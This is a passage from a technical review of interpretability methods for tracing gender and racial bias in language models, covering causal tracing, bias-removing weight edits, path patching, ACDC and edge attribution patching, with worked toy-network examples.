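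The map is harder to interpret because they added noise to every token in the sentence, whereas Meng and colleagues had corrupted only the subject. A model that receives only noise is unlikely to predict a pronoun at all. If the probabilities of "he" and "she" fall from 10% and 40% to 1% and 4%, the metric falls from 0.30 to 0.03, although "she" is still four times as likely as "he". A restored vector can then appear to carry bias because it makes both pronouns more likely. This is a particular problem at the end of the sentence, where "because" is often followed by a pronoun. It affects the result at the profession less, but restoring "nurse" also gives the model information that the sentence is about a person. The logit difference would have avoided the problem, since it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

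*BiasEdit* (2025) reports a similar pattern for gender and race in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. On sentences from StereoSet, a collection of stereotypes and their opposites, MLP layers matter much more than attention at the words that express the stereotype. This holds in layers 0 to 5 for gender, with a peak at layer 5, and in layers 0 to 10 for race.

### The edit that Cai and colleagues built on the map

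If the lower MLP layers add the association, changing their weights should remove it. Cai and colleagues treat the last matrix of an MLP layer as a memory that receives an input vector, the key, and returns an output vector, the value. They generated 20 strongly biased sentences for each of 299 professions and recorded the key at the profession's last token. They then used gradient descent to find a neutral value, an output vector that makes "he" and "she" equally likely while leaving the other words' probabilities unchanged. The new matrix Ŵ minimises

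‖Ŵ·E − V*‖² + ‖Ŵ·P − W·P‖²

where E holds the keys for the professions, V* their neutral values, P the keys for ordinary text and W the original matrix. The first term removes the bias and the second keeps everything else as it was. The problem has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + (V*Eᵀ − W·EEᵀ)(EEᵀ + PPᵀ)⁻¹

They estimated PPᵀ from Wikipedia and spread the change over layers 3 to 8.

They tested the edit on five models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, including GPT-J and two Llama models, and report that it reduced gender bias by 71.4% on average, compared with 40.6% for fine-tuning. The 71.4% figure does not match their own results, which average 59% across the five models and three bias tests. Only one of the fifteen reductions exceeds 71.4%. The same calculation gives 44% for fine-tuning, so the edit is still clearly better. Its average reduction is largest, at 67%, on the sentences built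 from the 299 professions used to make the edit, and is 50% on Winogender.

The edit does little damage to performance on other tasks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the edit lowered GPT-J's accuracy from 69.1% to 68.6%, while fine-tuning instead lowered it to 42.9%. Across seven such tests and five models, the edited model scored highest in 24 of 35 comparisons, which included the original model.

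Cai and colleagues also made the same edit higher up. For GPT-J, the gap between "he" and "she" in percentage points was:

| Test | Original model | Layers 3–8 | Layers 13–18 | Layers 21–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender | 12.30 | 5.20 | 13.56 | 21.04 |
| WinoBias | 19.87 | 9.06 | 12.88 | 28.10 |
| Professions | 23.38 | 7.48 | 12.80 | 23.13 |

They take this as confirmation of the map, which seems partly right. The edit acts at the profession's token, and the heads that read this token have probably done so by layer 21, so an edit there comes too late. Forcing a neutral prediction at that point may need such extreme values that the bias grows. But by the same reasoning, an early edit could work wherever the association is stored, as long as it changes the profession's vector before the heads read it. The comparison is therefore better evidence about when the model uses the profession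 than about which weights hold the stereotype. Geva and colleagues note that Hase and colleagues successfully edited facts away from the places that tracing picks out.

### Noise or another word?

Different layers can appear important depending on whether researchers corrupt a prompt by adding noise or by replacing the entity with a comparable one, as Vig and colleagues did. Zhang and Nanda repeated Meng's experiment both ways in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of facts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", restoring five MLP layers at a time. The effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16 when the prompt was corrupted with noise, but hardly peaked there when the subject was replaced. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

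Zhang and Nanda's explanation is that noise gives the model an input unlike its training data, which may break the mechanism under study. They offer some evidence from the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. One head in the first layer normally helps by detecting that a name has occurred before. Under noise, its usual attention pattern largely disappears, and the head appears to harm the prediction. Noise and replacement also identify different heads on this task, although all of them belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement, but they don't claim that results from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement gives the sharper peak.

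Replacing a word is also better than adding noise for studying bias. Noise on "nurse" removes the word's association with women, but also the information that it is a noun and refers to a person with a job. Replacing it with "carpenter" keeps that information and changes only which job it is. A map made with noise can therefore highlight vectors that the model needs to process the sentence at all.

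*Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the early MLP effect persists when activations are patched between sentences with a stereotypically male and a stereotypically female profession. The lower MLP layers at the profession were again mainly responsible for the change in the model's output. Patching more and more of these layers, starting with the first, did not always make the model prefer the other pronoun. The researchers suspect that when the model splits a profession into several tokens, as theirs does with "nurse", the last token may not carry all the information.

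Zhang and Nanda disregard the large effects in the first three layers of their maps because, in GPT-2, the first MLP layer strongly affects the output whatever the task. This also complicates the reading of bias maps, which often point to the same layers. If each point on a map covers a window of ten layers, from four below the centre to five above, every point from layer 0 to layer 4 includes the first MLP layer. Cai's edit worked in layers 3 to 8, which is some evidence that the effect isn't due to the first layer alone.

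The ten-layer window also limits how precisely a map can locate an effect. Neighbouring points share nine of their ten layers, so a peak at layer 17 refers to a band from 13 to 22. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several MLP layers together also gives a more pronounced peak than restoring each one separately and adding the effects. A window shows only the net effect of its layers, so it can hide opposing effects. In the models that Yan and colleagues studied, about half of the heads or neurons raise the bias metric and the other half lower it.

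### Personas and racial identities

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) examines how language models respond when told to answer as a particular kind of student. It tests 16 identities: four racial, four based on colour, four positive and four negative, including "Asian student", "Black student", "good student" and "dumb student". The models answered questions from MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Most of the work used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, with further tests on the 3B version and on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

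The effects on the answers are very small. Negative personas gave the correct option a probability only 0.0027 lower on average than positive ones, and racial personas showed no consistent pattern. To get a clearer signal, Poonia and Jain chose ten pairs of identities and kept, for each pair, only the questions that the model answered correctly as the first identity and incorrectly as the second. They patched activations from the first run into the second and measured

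(change in the correct option's logit) − (change in the mean logit of all four options)

MLP layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11 stood out in all ten pairs. Patching the first MLP layer at the identity word alone had nearly the same effect as patching it at every position, but the effect of patching only this word dropped quickly after that layer. The early MLP layers had no direct effect on the output. When Poonia and Jain changed a layer's contribution to the final vector while holding later layers' outputs fixed, only MLP layers near the end of the model affected the output.

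This fits the idea that early MLP layers process the identity and later heads use the result. The first-layer finding is less informative than it seems, though, because the two prompts usually differ in a single word, and patching the first MLP layer at that word is close to swapping the word itself. The vector that the layer transforms still contains little information about the word's context.

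Twelve attention heads had large effects on the correct answer's score, eight raising it and four lowering it. Five of the twelve, in layers 9 to 13, attended more to the identity word when it named a racial group, and three of these also attended more to colours, though less consistently. When Poonia and Jain replaced early MLP activations from a racial or colour persona with those from a positive or negative one, these heads' attention to the identity word dropped considerably. The early layers' output at the identity word therefore affects how much the later heads attend to it. However, Poonia and Jain classified the heads by attention alone and used only five questions per subject.

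Poonia and Jain also argue that the components introduce a bias that hampers reasoning. Their evidence is that patching in activations from the neutral "helpful assistant" improves the answers of the Asian and White personas, and that the effect is larger than for other pairs. This does not follow, because they kept only questions that the assistant got right and the student got wrong, as their appendix explains, so patching from the assistant would be expected to help. On questions that the student got right and the assistant got wrong, which they left out, the same method could make the student look like the better reasoner. The effect may be larger for these pairs because they also change two words, "helpful" to "Asian" and "assistant" to "student".

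Information about a group can also come from the style of a prompt rather than a single word. Van Koevering and Field patched each of 28 layers on 1,034 pairs of prompts that differed in whether they used language more common among women. They measured the KL divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. It was between 6.4 and 6.6 in layers 0 to 7, 5.9 at layer 15 and 5.4 at layer 22. They conclude that the early layers contribute most, but the divergence falls by only about 15% between layers 7 and 22, so the effect is not sharply localized. Hedges and tag questions are spread across a prompt, so there may be no single word, comparable to "nurse", at which to locate their effect.

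### Do other model families work the same way?

Cai and colleagues traced bias only in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which have similar designs. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran Meng's restoration procedure on 100 facts per model to compare how 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families recall facts. In most GPT and Llama models, early MLP layers had the largest effects at the last subject token. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers also had large effects, which stood out most in the 1.5-billion-parameter versions. This agrees with the persona study, where the first attention layer had an unusually large effect in Qwen but not in the Llama models.

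Choe and colleagues got a different result when they froze the layers with the most concentrated effects at their corrupted values and measured how much of the restored effect disappeared. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, freezing the MLP layer removed 84% of the effect and freezing the attention layer removed only 8%, compared with 70% and 31% in GPT-2 XL. By this test, Qwen depends on attention even less than GPT-2 XL does.

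They suggest that information can bypass a frozen attention layer, and give more weight to a third test, which sets the outputs of five consecutive layers at the last subject token to zero and counts how many of the model's top 50 tokens are close in meaning to words associated with the subject. Removing early attention lowered this count substantially in most Qwen models. But the count includes any related word, so it is a looser test than checking whether the model gives the right answer. The first two results may also be compatible. Early attention could bring in information that the MLP layers then have to transform, in which case restoring attention would help, but the model would still fail with the MLP layers frozen.

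The division between model families has exceptions. Early attention also matters in GPT-2 Large when it is restored and in Llama 3.2 3B when it is removed, and one of the DeepSeek models built on Qwen gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues tested whether Qwen's early attention only joins the tokens of multi-token names, but the pattern persisted with single-token subjects. They also could not explain it by MLP layer size, number of heads, attention type or vocabulary size.

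## How is an effect traced along one path between components?

Maps of effects by layer and token highlight early MLP layers at the profession and later attention heads at the end of the sentence. The heads may use what the MLP layers add, but patching the two separately cannot establish this, because both effects could be large even if the heads did not use the MLP layers' output. A patched head can also change the prediction by adding directly to the final vector or by changing what later components do, and its indirect effect combines the two.

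Meng and colleagues blocked some of these routes by freezing the MLP layers at one token. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced to find the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, is much more selective. It lets a change travel from one component, the sender, to one chosen input of another, the receiver.

### Four runs of the model

The receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head. It can also be the final vector at the last position, if the aim is to find out whether the sender affects the output directly. Wang and colleagues run the model four times:

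1. They run it on a second prompt and store all activations.
2. They run it on the original prompt and store all activations.
3. They run it on the original prompt again, giving the sender its value from the second prompt and holding every other head at its value from the original one. They record what the receiver's input becomes.
4. They run it on the original prompt once more, replace only the receiver's input with the recorded one, let everything after it recompute and measure the output.

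The effect of the path is the difference between the outputs of the fourth and second runs. Holding the other heads fixed in the third run stops the change from reaching the receiver through them. In the fourth run the sender has its original value again, so the change can reach the output only through the receiver.

When the receiver is an attention head, what one learns depends on which of its inputs one patches. Suppose the two prompts are "The nurse said that" and "The carpenter said that", the sender is an early MLP layer at the profession, and the receiver is a late head at "that". If patching the path to the head's value input shifts the model's preference from "she" towards "he", the head copies gendered information that the MLP layer wrote. If patching the path to the key input causes the shift instead, the MLP layer affects how strongly the head attends to the profession. Poonia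 and Jain's persona experiments provide tentative evidence of the second kind of influence, since replacing early MLP activations changed how much later heads attended to the identity word.

Wang and colleagues use "direct effect" to mean the part of a head's influence that doesn't pass through other heads, whereas in Vig's mediation analysis it meant the part of the prompt's influence that doesn't pass through the head.

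### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose that a component a has the value 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the second, and that the rest of the network is

m = 0.6a

b = 0.8a + 0.5m

logit difference = a + 0.5m + b

On the original prompt m is 1.2, b is 2.2 and the logit difference is 4.8. On the second prompt all of them are 0. The change in a can reach the output along four paths:

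| Path | Calculation | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| a → output | 2 | 2.0 |
| a → m → output | 0.5 × 0.6 × 2 | 0.6 |
| a → b → output | 0.8 × 2 | 1.6 |
| a → m → b → output | 0.5 × 0.6 × 2 | 0.6 |

The four effects add up to the total of 4.8. Patching whole components gives 4.8 for a, 1.2 for m and 2.2 for b. These add up to 8.2, more than the total, because the effect of a includes everything that passes through m and b. Those three numbers don't show that a sends 2.0 directly to the output.

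The effects in the toy network also depend on which components one holds fixed. Wang and colleagues fix only attention heads and let the MLP layers recompute. If a and b are heads and m is an MLP layer, the change in a therefore reaches b both directly and through m, and the path from a to b has an effect of 2.2 rather than 1.6. The direct effect of a on the output becomes 2.6 rather than 2.0. This method is convenient for studying heads but less so for studying bias, because the effect of an MLP layer that associates "nurse" with women could be mistaken for a connection between two heads.

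Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, remove this restriction. They copy each component once for every later component that uses its output, and repeat this until each path has its own copy of the input. Treating a as the input, the toy network becomes

logit difference = a₁ + 0.5 · 0.6 · a₂ + 0.8 · a₃ + 0.5 · 0.6 · a₄

In an ordinary run, all four copies equal 2. Setting only a₃ to 0 gives the effect of the path a → b → output, whether m is a head or an MLP layer.

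They also turn the experiment around. Rather than change one path and look for a large effect, they state which paths matter, give all the others the second prompt and check that the output hardly changes. Someone might claim that only a → output and a → b → output matter. Setting a₂ and a₄ to 0 lowers the logit difference from 4.8 to 3.6, so the claim explains 75% of the effect. In general,

proportion explained = 1 − (average change when the other paths get the second prompt) / (average change when all paths get it)

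The averages use the absolute size of each change, so increases on some prompts cannot cancel decreases on others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that Wang's measure of faithfulness compares two averages, which allows this cancellation. It could easily happen in a study of bias, for example if a patch made "she" more likely after some professions and less likely after others.

Path effects add up in this example only because the network is linear. Suppose instead that

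b = ReLU(0.8a + 0.5m − 1)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. On the original prompt b is now 1.2. Patching the edge from a to b alone lowers b by 1.2, patching the edge from m to b alone lowers it by 0.6, and patching both lowers it by 1.2, not 1.8. The total effect on the logit difference is 3.8, but the four path effects sum to 4.4.

The effect of the path through m also depends on which prompt one starts from, and is either 0.6 or zero. If one starts from the second prompt and restores the original values, the edge from a to b alone raises b by 0.6, the edge from m to b alone does nothing, and the two together raise b by 1.2. Vaidvanathan and colleagues described the same kind of interaction between whole components, and analysing paths instead doesn't remove it.

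### From the predicted name back to its source

The name-completion circuit is the standard example of the method. For the second prompt in each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the sentence structure of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" but used three unrelated names. They averaged over more than 200 pairs. GPT-2 small favours the correct name by an average logit difference of 3.56.

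They started at the output, testing every head at the last position as a sender to the final vector. After finding the heads that matter there, they made those heads' inputs the new receivers and searched again. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from 0.

| Receiver | Heads found | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Final vector | Name Movers: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it |
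| Final vector | Negative Name Movers: 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Queries of the Name Movers | S-Inhibition heads: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Attend to the second "John" and turn the Name Movers away from the first |
| Values of the S-Inhibition heads | Duplicate Token heads: 0.1, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Values of the S-Inhibition heads | Induction heads: 5.5, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first |
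| Keys of the Induction heads | Previous Token heads: 2.2, 4.11 | Attend from "went" to the "John" before it |

Three less clear-cut heads act through the keys of the S-Inhibition heads, and eight backup heads take over if one removes the Name Movers. These two groups bring the total to 26 heads.

From input to output, the circuit detects that "John" has occurred twice, suppresses attention to it and copies the remaining name. At each step of the search, Wang and colleagues had to decide which input to follow. They followed the queries of the Name Movers because the values appeared simply to copy names, and "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much information about the task.

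Along these paths, the S-Inhibition heads mainly pass on where the first "John" is, and only secondarily which name it is. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in these heads' outputs from sentences with other names or a different order. The logit difference is 3.55 when both the name and the position are correct, 1.77 when only the name is wrong, −0.99 when only the position is wrong, and −3.16 when both are wrong. A negative difference means the model prefers "John".

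A head on the path between "nurse" and the pronoun may have a large effect without carrying any information about gender. It may only influence where a later head attends, in which case a probe for gender would detect nothing there.

The circuit retains 87% of the logit difference when all other heads are replaced by averages. But Wang and colleagues also searched for groups of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently. Removing some of these groups made the two differ by up to 3.09, almost as much as the whole effect. They also did not explain the MLP layers, although the model cannot do the task with only the first one.

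Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used their stricter measure to test the textbook account of how a two-layer transformer without MLP layers completes repeated text. If "Nathan" appears earlier in a text, such a model completes a later "N" with "athan". According to this account, a first-layer head records at "athan" that "N" came before it, and a second-layer head finds this record and copies "athan". On ordinary web text, the paths in this account explained only 28.2% of what the second-layer heads contribute.

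They then added paths where the account failed. Letting other first-layer heads pass on information about the same tokens raised the figure to 48.6%, and including a few tokens further back raised it to 55.2%. One of the two second-layer heads also favoured any word that had already occurred, whatever came before it, and adding the paths for this behaviour raised the figure to 73.5%. The textbook mechanism is real but accounts for a minority of what these heads do. Similarly, an account in which one head copies gender from the profession could be correct but explain only a minority of what that head does.

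### Following entities in larger models

Social bias depends on how a model connects an entity to what it predicts later. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used path patching to study such connections in prompts about boxes. A prompt might state that the peach is in Box 1, list the contents of six other boxes, add "Put the watch into Box 1" and end with "Box 1 contains the". Both "peach" and "watch" are correct completions. The study paired each prompt with a second one that had the same structure but different objects.

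In CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model for programming, they worked backwards through four groups of heads:

- Group A, at the last word in later layers, attends to the object and raises its logit.
- Group B, at the same word in middle layers, attends to the box number in the question and affects the queries of group A.
- Group C, at that box number, attends to the earlier mention of the same number and supplies the values of group B.
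- Group D, at the earlier mention, attends to the phrase around it and supplies the values of group C.

As in the name-completion circuit, group B sends group A the object's position in the text rather than its identity, but this circuit is far less compact. The groups have 45, 26, 25 and 10 heads for the object that was there from the start, and 37, 20, 40 and 21 for the object added later. Tang and colleagues set these group sizes by ranking the heads by effect and cutting the list where the curve flattens.

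The circuits for the two objects share few heads in groups C and D. But when Tang and colleagues replaced one group at a time with its counterpart from the other circuit, group D was the best substitute. Different heads can therefore perform the same function in different parts of a prompt, so counting shared heads would understate how similar the two circuits are.

They tested each circuit by replacing the outputs of all heads outside it with averages and checking how often the object was still among the two most likely next words. In Gemma-2-2B, a smaller Google model, the circuit for the added object had 33 heads and was not accurate enough, so they added heads one at a time until it reached 90% of the full model's accuracy, which took 41 heads. Because they built the circuit to meet this target, reaching 90% is little evidence that the circuit is correct. The test also covers only the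 first word of the answer, on prompts where the model gets that word right. Across all prompts, including those where the first word was wrong, CodeLlama listed the full contents of the box correctly about 19% of the time and Gemma 1%.

### Paths that carry gender

There is less path-level evidence on gender itself. Mathwin and colleagues (2023) sketched a preliminary circuit in GPT-2 small for predicting the pronoun that ends a rhetorical question such as "isn't he". The pronoun depends on the gender of a name earlier in the sentence. Such a circuit can show how gender reaches the prediction, but not how the model comes to associate a word like "nurse" with a gender.

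Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, studied something closer to a social bias. They tested five search-engine encoders, which turn a query and a document into vectors and multiply the two to score the match. For 118 queries where gender should be irrelevant, they compared versions of the same document with male, female and neutral words. Earlier work had found that such encoders often score the male version higher.

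They used path patching with MLP layers recomputed, as Wang and colleagues did, and took the final vector as the receiver. In the encoders they describe in detail, five heads in the last two layers had the largest effects, and the two strongest were in the last layer. The same heads mattered in comparisons of male and female, male and neutral, and female and neutral wording. In MiniLM, a smaller encoder, the effect was spread over more heads.

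Ablating the heads reduced the differences in score, most of all between male and female versions. It did not reduce the largest differences between gendered and neutral versions. In those cases the query contains the neutral word, such as "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?", so the neutral document matches more words. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff conclude that the heads carry word matching as well as gender, and that this is why ablation failed in these cases. This reasoning seems backwards, because if the match reached the score through these heads, ablating them should have reduced those differences too. The heads also attend more to words from the query when the document is relevant, which is better evidence that they carry both, although attention alone doesn't show what a head contributes.

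They also place the origin of the gender signal in the input embeddings, because patching the vector at the gendered word has an effect before the first layer. But the two documents differ only in their gendered words, so any effect has to start at those words. The result doesn't show whether the embedding already holds the association that raises the score or whether later layers add it.

A model may also process gender along a different path when a prompt states it than when a name implies it. In an informal forum experiment on GPT-2 small, with 20 prompts of each kind, ablating five heads moved the average logit difference for the expected pronoun from 0.107 to −0.038 when gender came from names such as "Alice". When the prompt said "Alex, who is female", patching identified a set of candidate heads that had only two in common with the first set. Ablating these candidates appeared to strengthen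 the preference for the expected pronoun, to 0.408, so the test did not confirm that the model relies on them for stated gender.

The second result is less certain than it looks, because the write-up gives two different baselines for the explicit-gender logit difference. The baseline results list it as 0.574, but the ablation results imply about 0.291. Measured from 0.574, the same ablation would have weakened the preference. The experiment also patched whole heads, so its results can suggest that the two kinds of prompt depend on different components, but not which paths the effects take.

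### What a backward search can miss

Searching backwards tests one connection at a time instead of all of the roughly 10¹⁷ paths in GPT-2 small, but it still takes a lot of computation. With 144 heads as possible senders and 200 prompt pairs, the first step repeats the third and fourth runs 28,800 times, and each new receiver adds more repetitions. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes gradient methods that instead estimate the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass.

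The search is also greedy: it keeps the strongest connections at each step and looks further back only from those. It can miss a path whose effect is divided among many weak connections, and if it misses a head near the output, it will also miss whatever feeds only that head. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a further problem, using the example of components that determine the output by majority vote. Any majority can reproduce the output, so a set of paths can pass the test perfectly while leaving out almost half of the components that contribute to it.

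Their own automated search is even simpler. It ranks the heads by effect and adds them in that order. They tested it on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which GPT-2 usually continues with a larger number. Of the model's 144 heads, two accounted for 72.8% of the effect and eight for 98.0%, so a simple search can be good enough when few heads matter.

Path patching can only trace what differs between the two prompts. In the number example, the second prompt always contained another number. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspected that heads 5.6 and 6.1 help the model recognise that the token is a number. Adding noise to the number while letting only one of these heads respond lowered the probability of a numerical completion from 88.1% to 82.5% for one head and 83.9% for the other. Using a different number instead left it at about 88% for both heads. Path patching with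 pairs of numbers would therefore leave these heads out of the circuit.

Replacing "nurse" with "carpenter" hides any head that only detects that a person has a job. The swap also captures every other difference between the two words, such as their associations with hospitals or tools. Comparing the model's predictions for "he" and "she" filters out most of the irrelevant differences, so the prompt pair and the metric together determine which circuit is found.

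A circuit can also fail to carry over to slightly different prompts. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions "Mary" a second time, the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. The S-Inhibition heads then also attended to the repeated "Mary". This fits the proposed mechanism, which depends on only one name being repeated, but the heads' behavior could not be seen with the original prompts. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT‑2* (2025) reports that a small fraction of components nearly reproduces the model's choice between "walk" and "walks" in simple sentences, but that more complex sentences require substantially more components.

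For some behaviours, a suitable second prompt is hard to construct. Tang and colleagues could not find a circuit for instructions that remove an object from a box. The mechanism works by not predicting something, and many second prompts would describe an impossible event, such as removing an object that was never there. A model that avoids a stereotype might pose a similar problem.

### Splitting an MLP layer's input

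Searching edge by edge finds the links of a path but doesn't measure the path as a unit. The main obstacle is the MLP layers. If a head and the existing residual stream both enter an MLP layer, removing the head's contribution also changes how the layer responds to the rest. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, address this by writing the output of the layer as

MLP(h + x) = MLP(h) + MLP(x) + compensation

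where h comes from the attention heads and x was already in the residual stream. The compensation term is whatever is needed to make the two sides equal. Repeating the split for each head in GPT-2 small gives 29 components per layer: the unchanged stream, 12 heads, the MLP layer acting on the stream, 12 combinations of a head followed by the MLP layer, two compensation terms and a bias term. A chain can now run through "head 7, then the MLP layer" without including what the MLP layer does with the other heads.

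The decomposition is exact only because of how it defines the compensation term. In the toy network with the ReLU, b receives 1.6 from a and 0.6 from m. The function gives 0.6 for a's input alone, 0 for m's alone and 1.2 for both together. The compensation term is therefore 0.6, half of the output. It comes from the interaction between the two inputs, so it belongs to neither path. Chen, Yang and colleagues leave this term out and build their paths from the other components.

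Two further steps extract paths from this decomposition. First, an automated search prunes the graph to a circuit, separately for each small batch of prompts instead of once for the whole dataset. The search is then repeated on two altered versions of each prompt. One keeps the general content but lacks the skill under study, and the other isolates what the model would predict from the last token alone. A path's score is the share of prompts for which it appears in the original prompt's circuit but in neither of the altered versions' circuits. The paths that score above a threshold make up the skill.

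An earlier version of *Skill Path* (2024) gives a score of 0.6 to one path for the induction skill, the kind of copying that completes "N" with "athan". The path runs from head 7 and the MLP layer in layer 0, through head 1 and the MLP layer in layer 2, to head 11 in layer 5 (counting layers from 0 but heads from 1). The score means that the path met the condition for 60% of the prompts. It doesn't measure how much the path changes the output, so it isn't comparable to the 1.6 or 0.6 in the toy network.

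To test the paths, Chen, Yang and colleagues removed them and checked how often the model still gave its original answer. On 500 induction prompts, removing the 466 induction paths lowered this share from 100% to 0%, while removing 500 random paths lowered it to 29%. The extracted paths clearly matter more than random ones, but removing the induction paths also lowered the share to 0% on prompts for a simpler skill, passing on information about the previous token. Removing the paths for more complex skills had much the same effect on every kind of prompt.

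Chen, Yang and colleagues attribute this to complex skills building on simpler ones, and many of the extracted paths do overlap. But the results would look similar if the method had found paths that GPT-2 small needs for almost any prediction. A similar test of gender bias would have to show that removing the paths from "nurse" to "she" leaves other predictions intact. Their experiments cover only GPT-2 small and three general skills. They also note that the computation needed for the search grows with the square of both the number of layers and the number of components per layer.

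## Can the important connections be found automatically?

Wang and colleagues searched backwards by hand, choosing at each step which heads to follow and through which inputs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) turned this search into an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). Researchers still choose the prompts, the metric and the level of detail, and the algorithm then selects which edges to keep.

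### Testing one edge at a time

ACDC starts with the full graph and visits the components in order, from the output back to the input. At each component it takes the incoming edges one by one and replaces what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. It removes the edge for good if

D(full model, graph without this edge) − D(full model, graph so far) < τ

where D is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, averaged over the prompts, and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

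ACDC works well on some tasks. For example, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. For this behaviour, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But Conmy and colleagues describe the algorithm as not robust. Its results depend heavily on the corrupted prompts and, in one case, on the order in which it tested the edges.

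In the toy network with the ReLU, where b receives 1.6 from a and 0.6 from m and subtracts 1, the order in which ACDC tests edges can change which ones it keeps. Suppose that ACDC uses the fall in the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, with a threshold of 0.7. If it tests the edge from m first, b falls by 0.6 and ACDC removes the edge. Removing the edge from a then also lowers b by only 0.6, so ACDC removes that edge too and b has no inputs left. If ACDC tests the edge from a first, b falls by 1.2 and ACDC keeps the edge. ACDC normally tests edges from later components first, which is the worse order here.

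The main drawback is cost. Each test takes a forward pass on every prompt, so 200 prompts and the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small require about 6.5 million single-prompt runs. CodeLlama-13B has 3.88 million edges by the count of Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, and each run is also far slower. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of edges, which itself grows roughly with the square of the number of components. (The paper that introduced the main alternative calls the growth exponential, which doesn't fit the algorithm.)

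### Scoring every edge with one backward pass

That alternative is edge attribution patching, or EAP, from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. It estimates what patching an edge would do from the slope of the metric. If an edge e has the value e_clean on the clean prompt and e_corr on the corrupted one, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

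metric after patching ≈ metric before + (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂metric/∂e

The last term is the edge's score. It would be exact if the metric changed linearly as the edge moved from one value to the other.

This formula still seems to need a separate gradient for each edge. It doesn't, because the input to a component is a sum of the edges that enter it. Adding a small amount to any term of a sum changes the sum by that amount, so the gradient for an edge equals the gradient at the receiver's input, and all edges entering the same input share it. The score for the edge from u to v becomes

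(output of u on the corrupted prompt − output of u on the clean prompt) · (gradient at the input of v)

Everything in this expression comes from three passes through the model:

1. A forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives every component's corrupted output.
2. A forward pass on the clean prompt gives every clean output and the metric.
3. A backward pass from the metric gives the gradient at every component's input.

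For GPT-2 small, that means 157 differences and 445 gradients (three per head, one per MLP layer and one for the final vector). The 32,491 scores are products of these stored vectors, so computing them requires no further runs of the model. Researchers average the scores over many prompt pairs, rank the edges by absolute value and keep as many of the top edges as they want.

Syed and colleagues compared the resulting circuits with ones that researchers had found by hand. EAP recovered the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, although its estimates of individual effects were poor. On a task of completing Python documentation in a small model, EAP's scores were about twice as large as the effects of real patches and correlated only weakly with them (R² = 0.27). Because EAP approximates ACDC, its better results should raise some suspicion about the test. Syed and colleagues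 point out that hand-found circuits are imperfect, and the test only requires ranking the right edges near the top. They also found that running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone.

### Where the slope misleads

In the toy network, EAP's error comes from the ReLU. At the clean run, b is active, so its output changes one for one with its input and the gradient is 1. EAP therefore estimates that patching the edge from a lowers the logit difference by 1.6. The true fall is 1.2, because b reaches zero partway through the change. Taking the gradient at the corrupted run instead gives an estimate of no effect, because b is inactive there and the gradient is 0.

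Softmax can cause the same problem in a real attention head. If a head puts 99% of its attention on "nurse", a slight change in its query hardly changes the weights, so the gradient is close to zero, but replacing the query could send the attention elsewhere. The choice of metric can also make the gradient zero. KL divergence from the clean run has its minimum, zero, at the clean run, so its gradient there is zero and EAP with this metric gives every edge a score of 0.

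Hanna and colleagues address this with integrated gradients. In their method, EAP-IG, the model runs on blends of the two prompts, made by mixing their token vectors, and the gradient in the score becomes an average over the blends:

(difference in the output of u) · (1/n) · Σₖ (gradient at the input of v on blend k)

Blend k is k/n of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. The paper uses five blends, so in theory its method takes about five times as long as EAP, regardless of the number of edges.

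In the toy network, b becomes active 45% of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Its gradient is 0 for the first two blends and 1 for the other three, an average of 0.6. For the two edges into b, the estimated or measured falls in the logit difference are:

| Method | a → b | m → b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching from the clean run | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Exact patching from the corrupted run | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
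| EAP, gradient at the clean run | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
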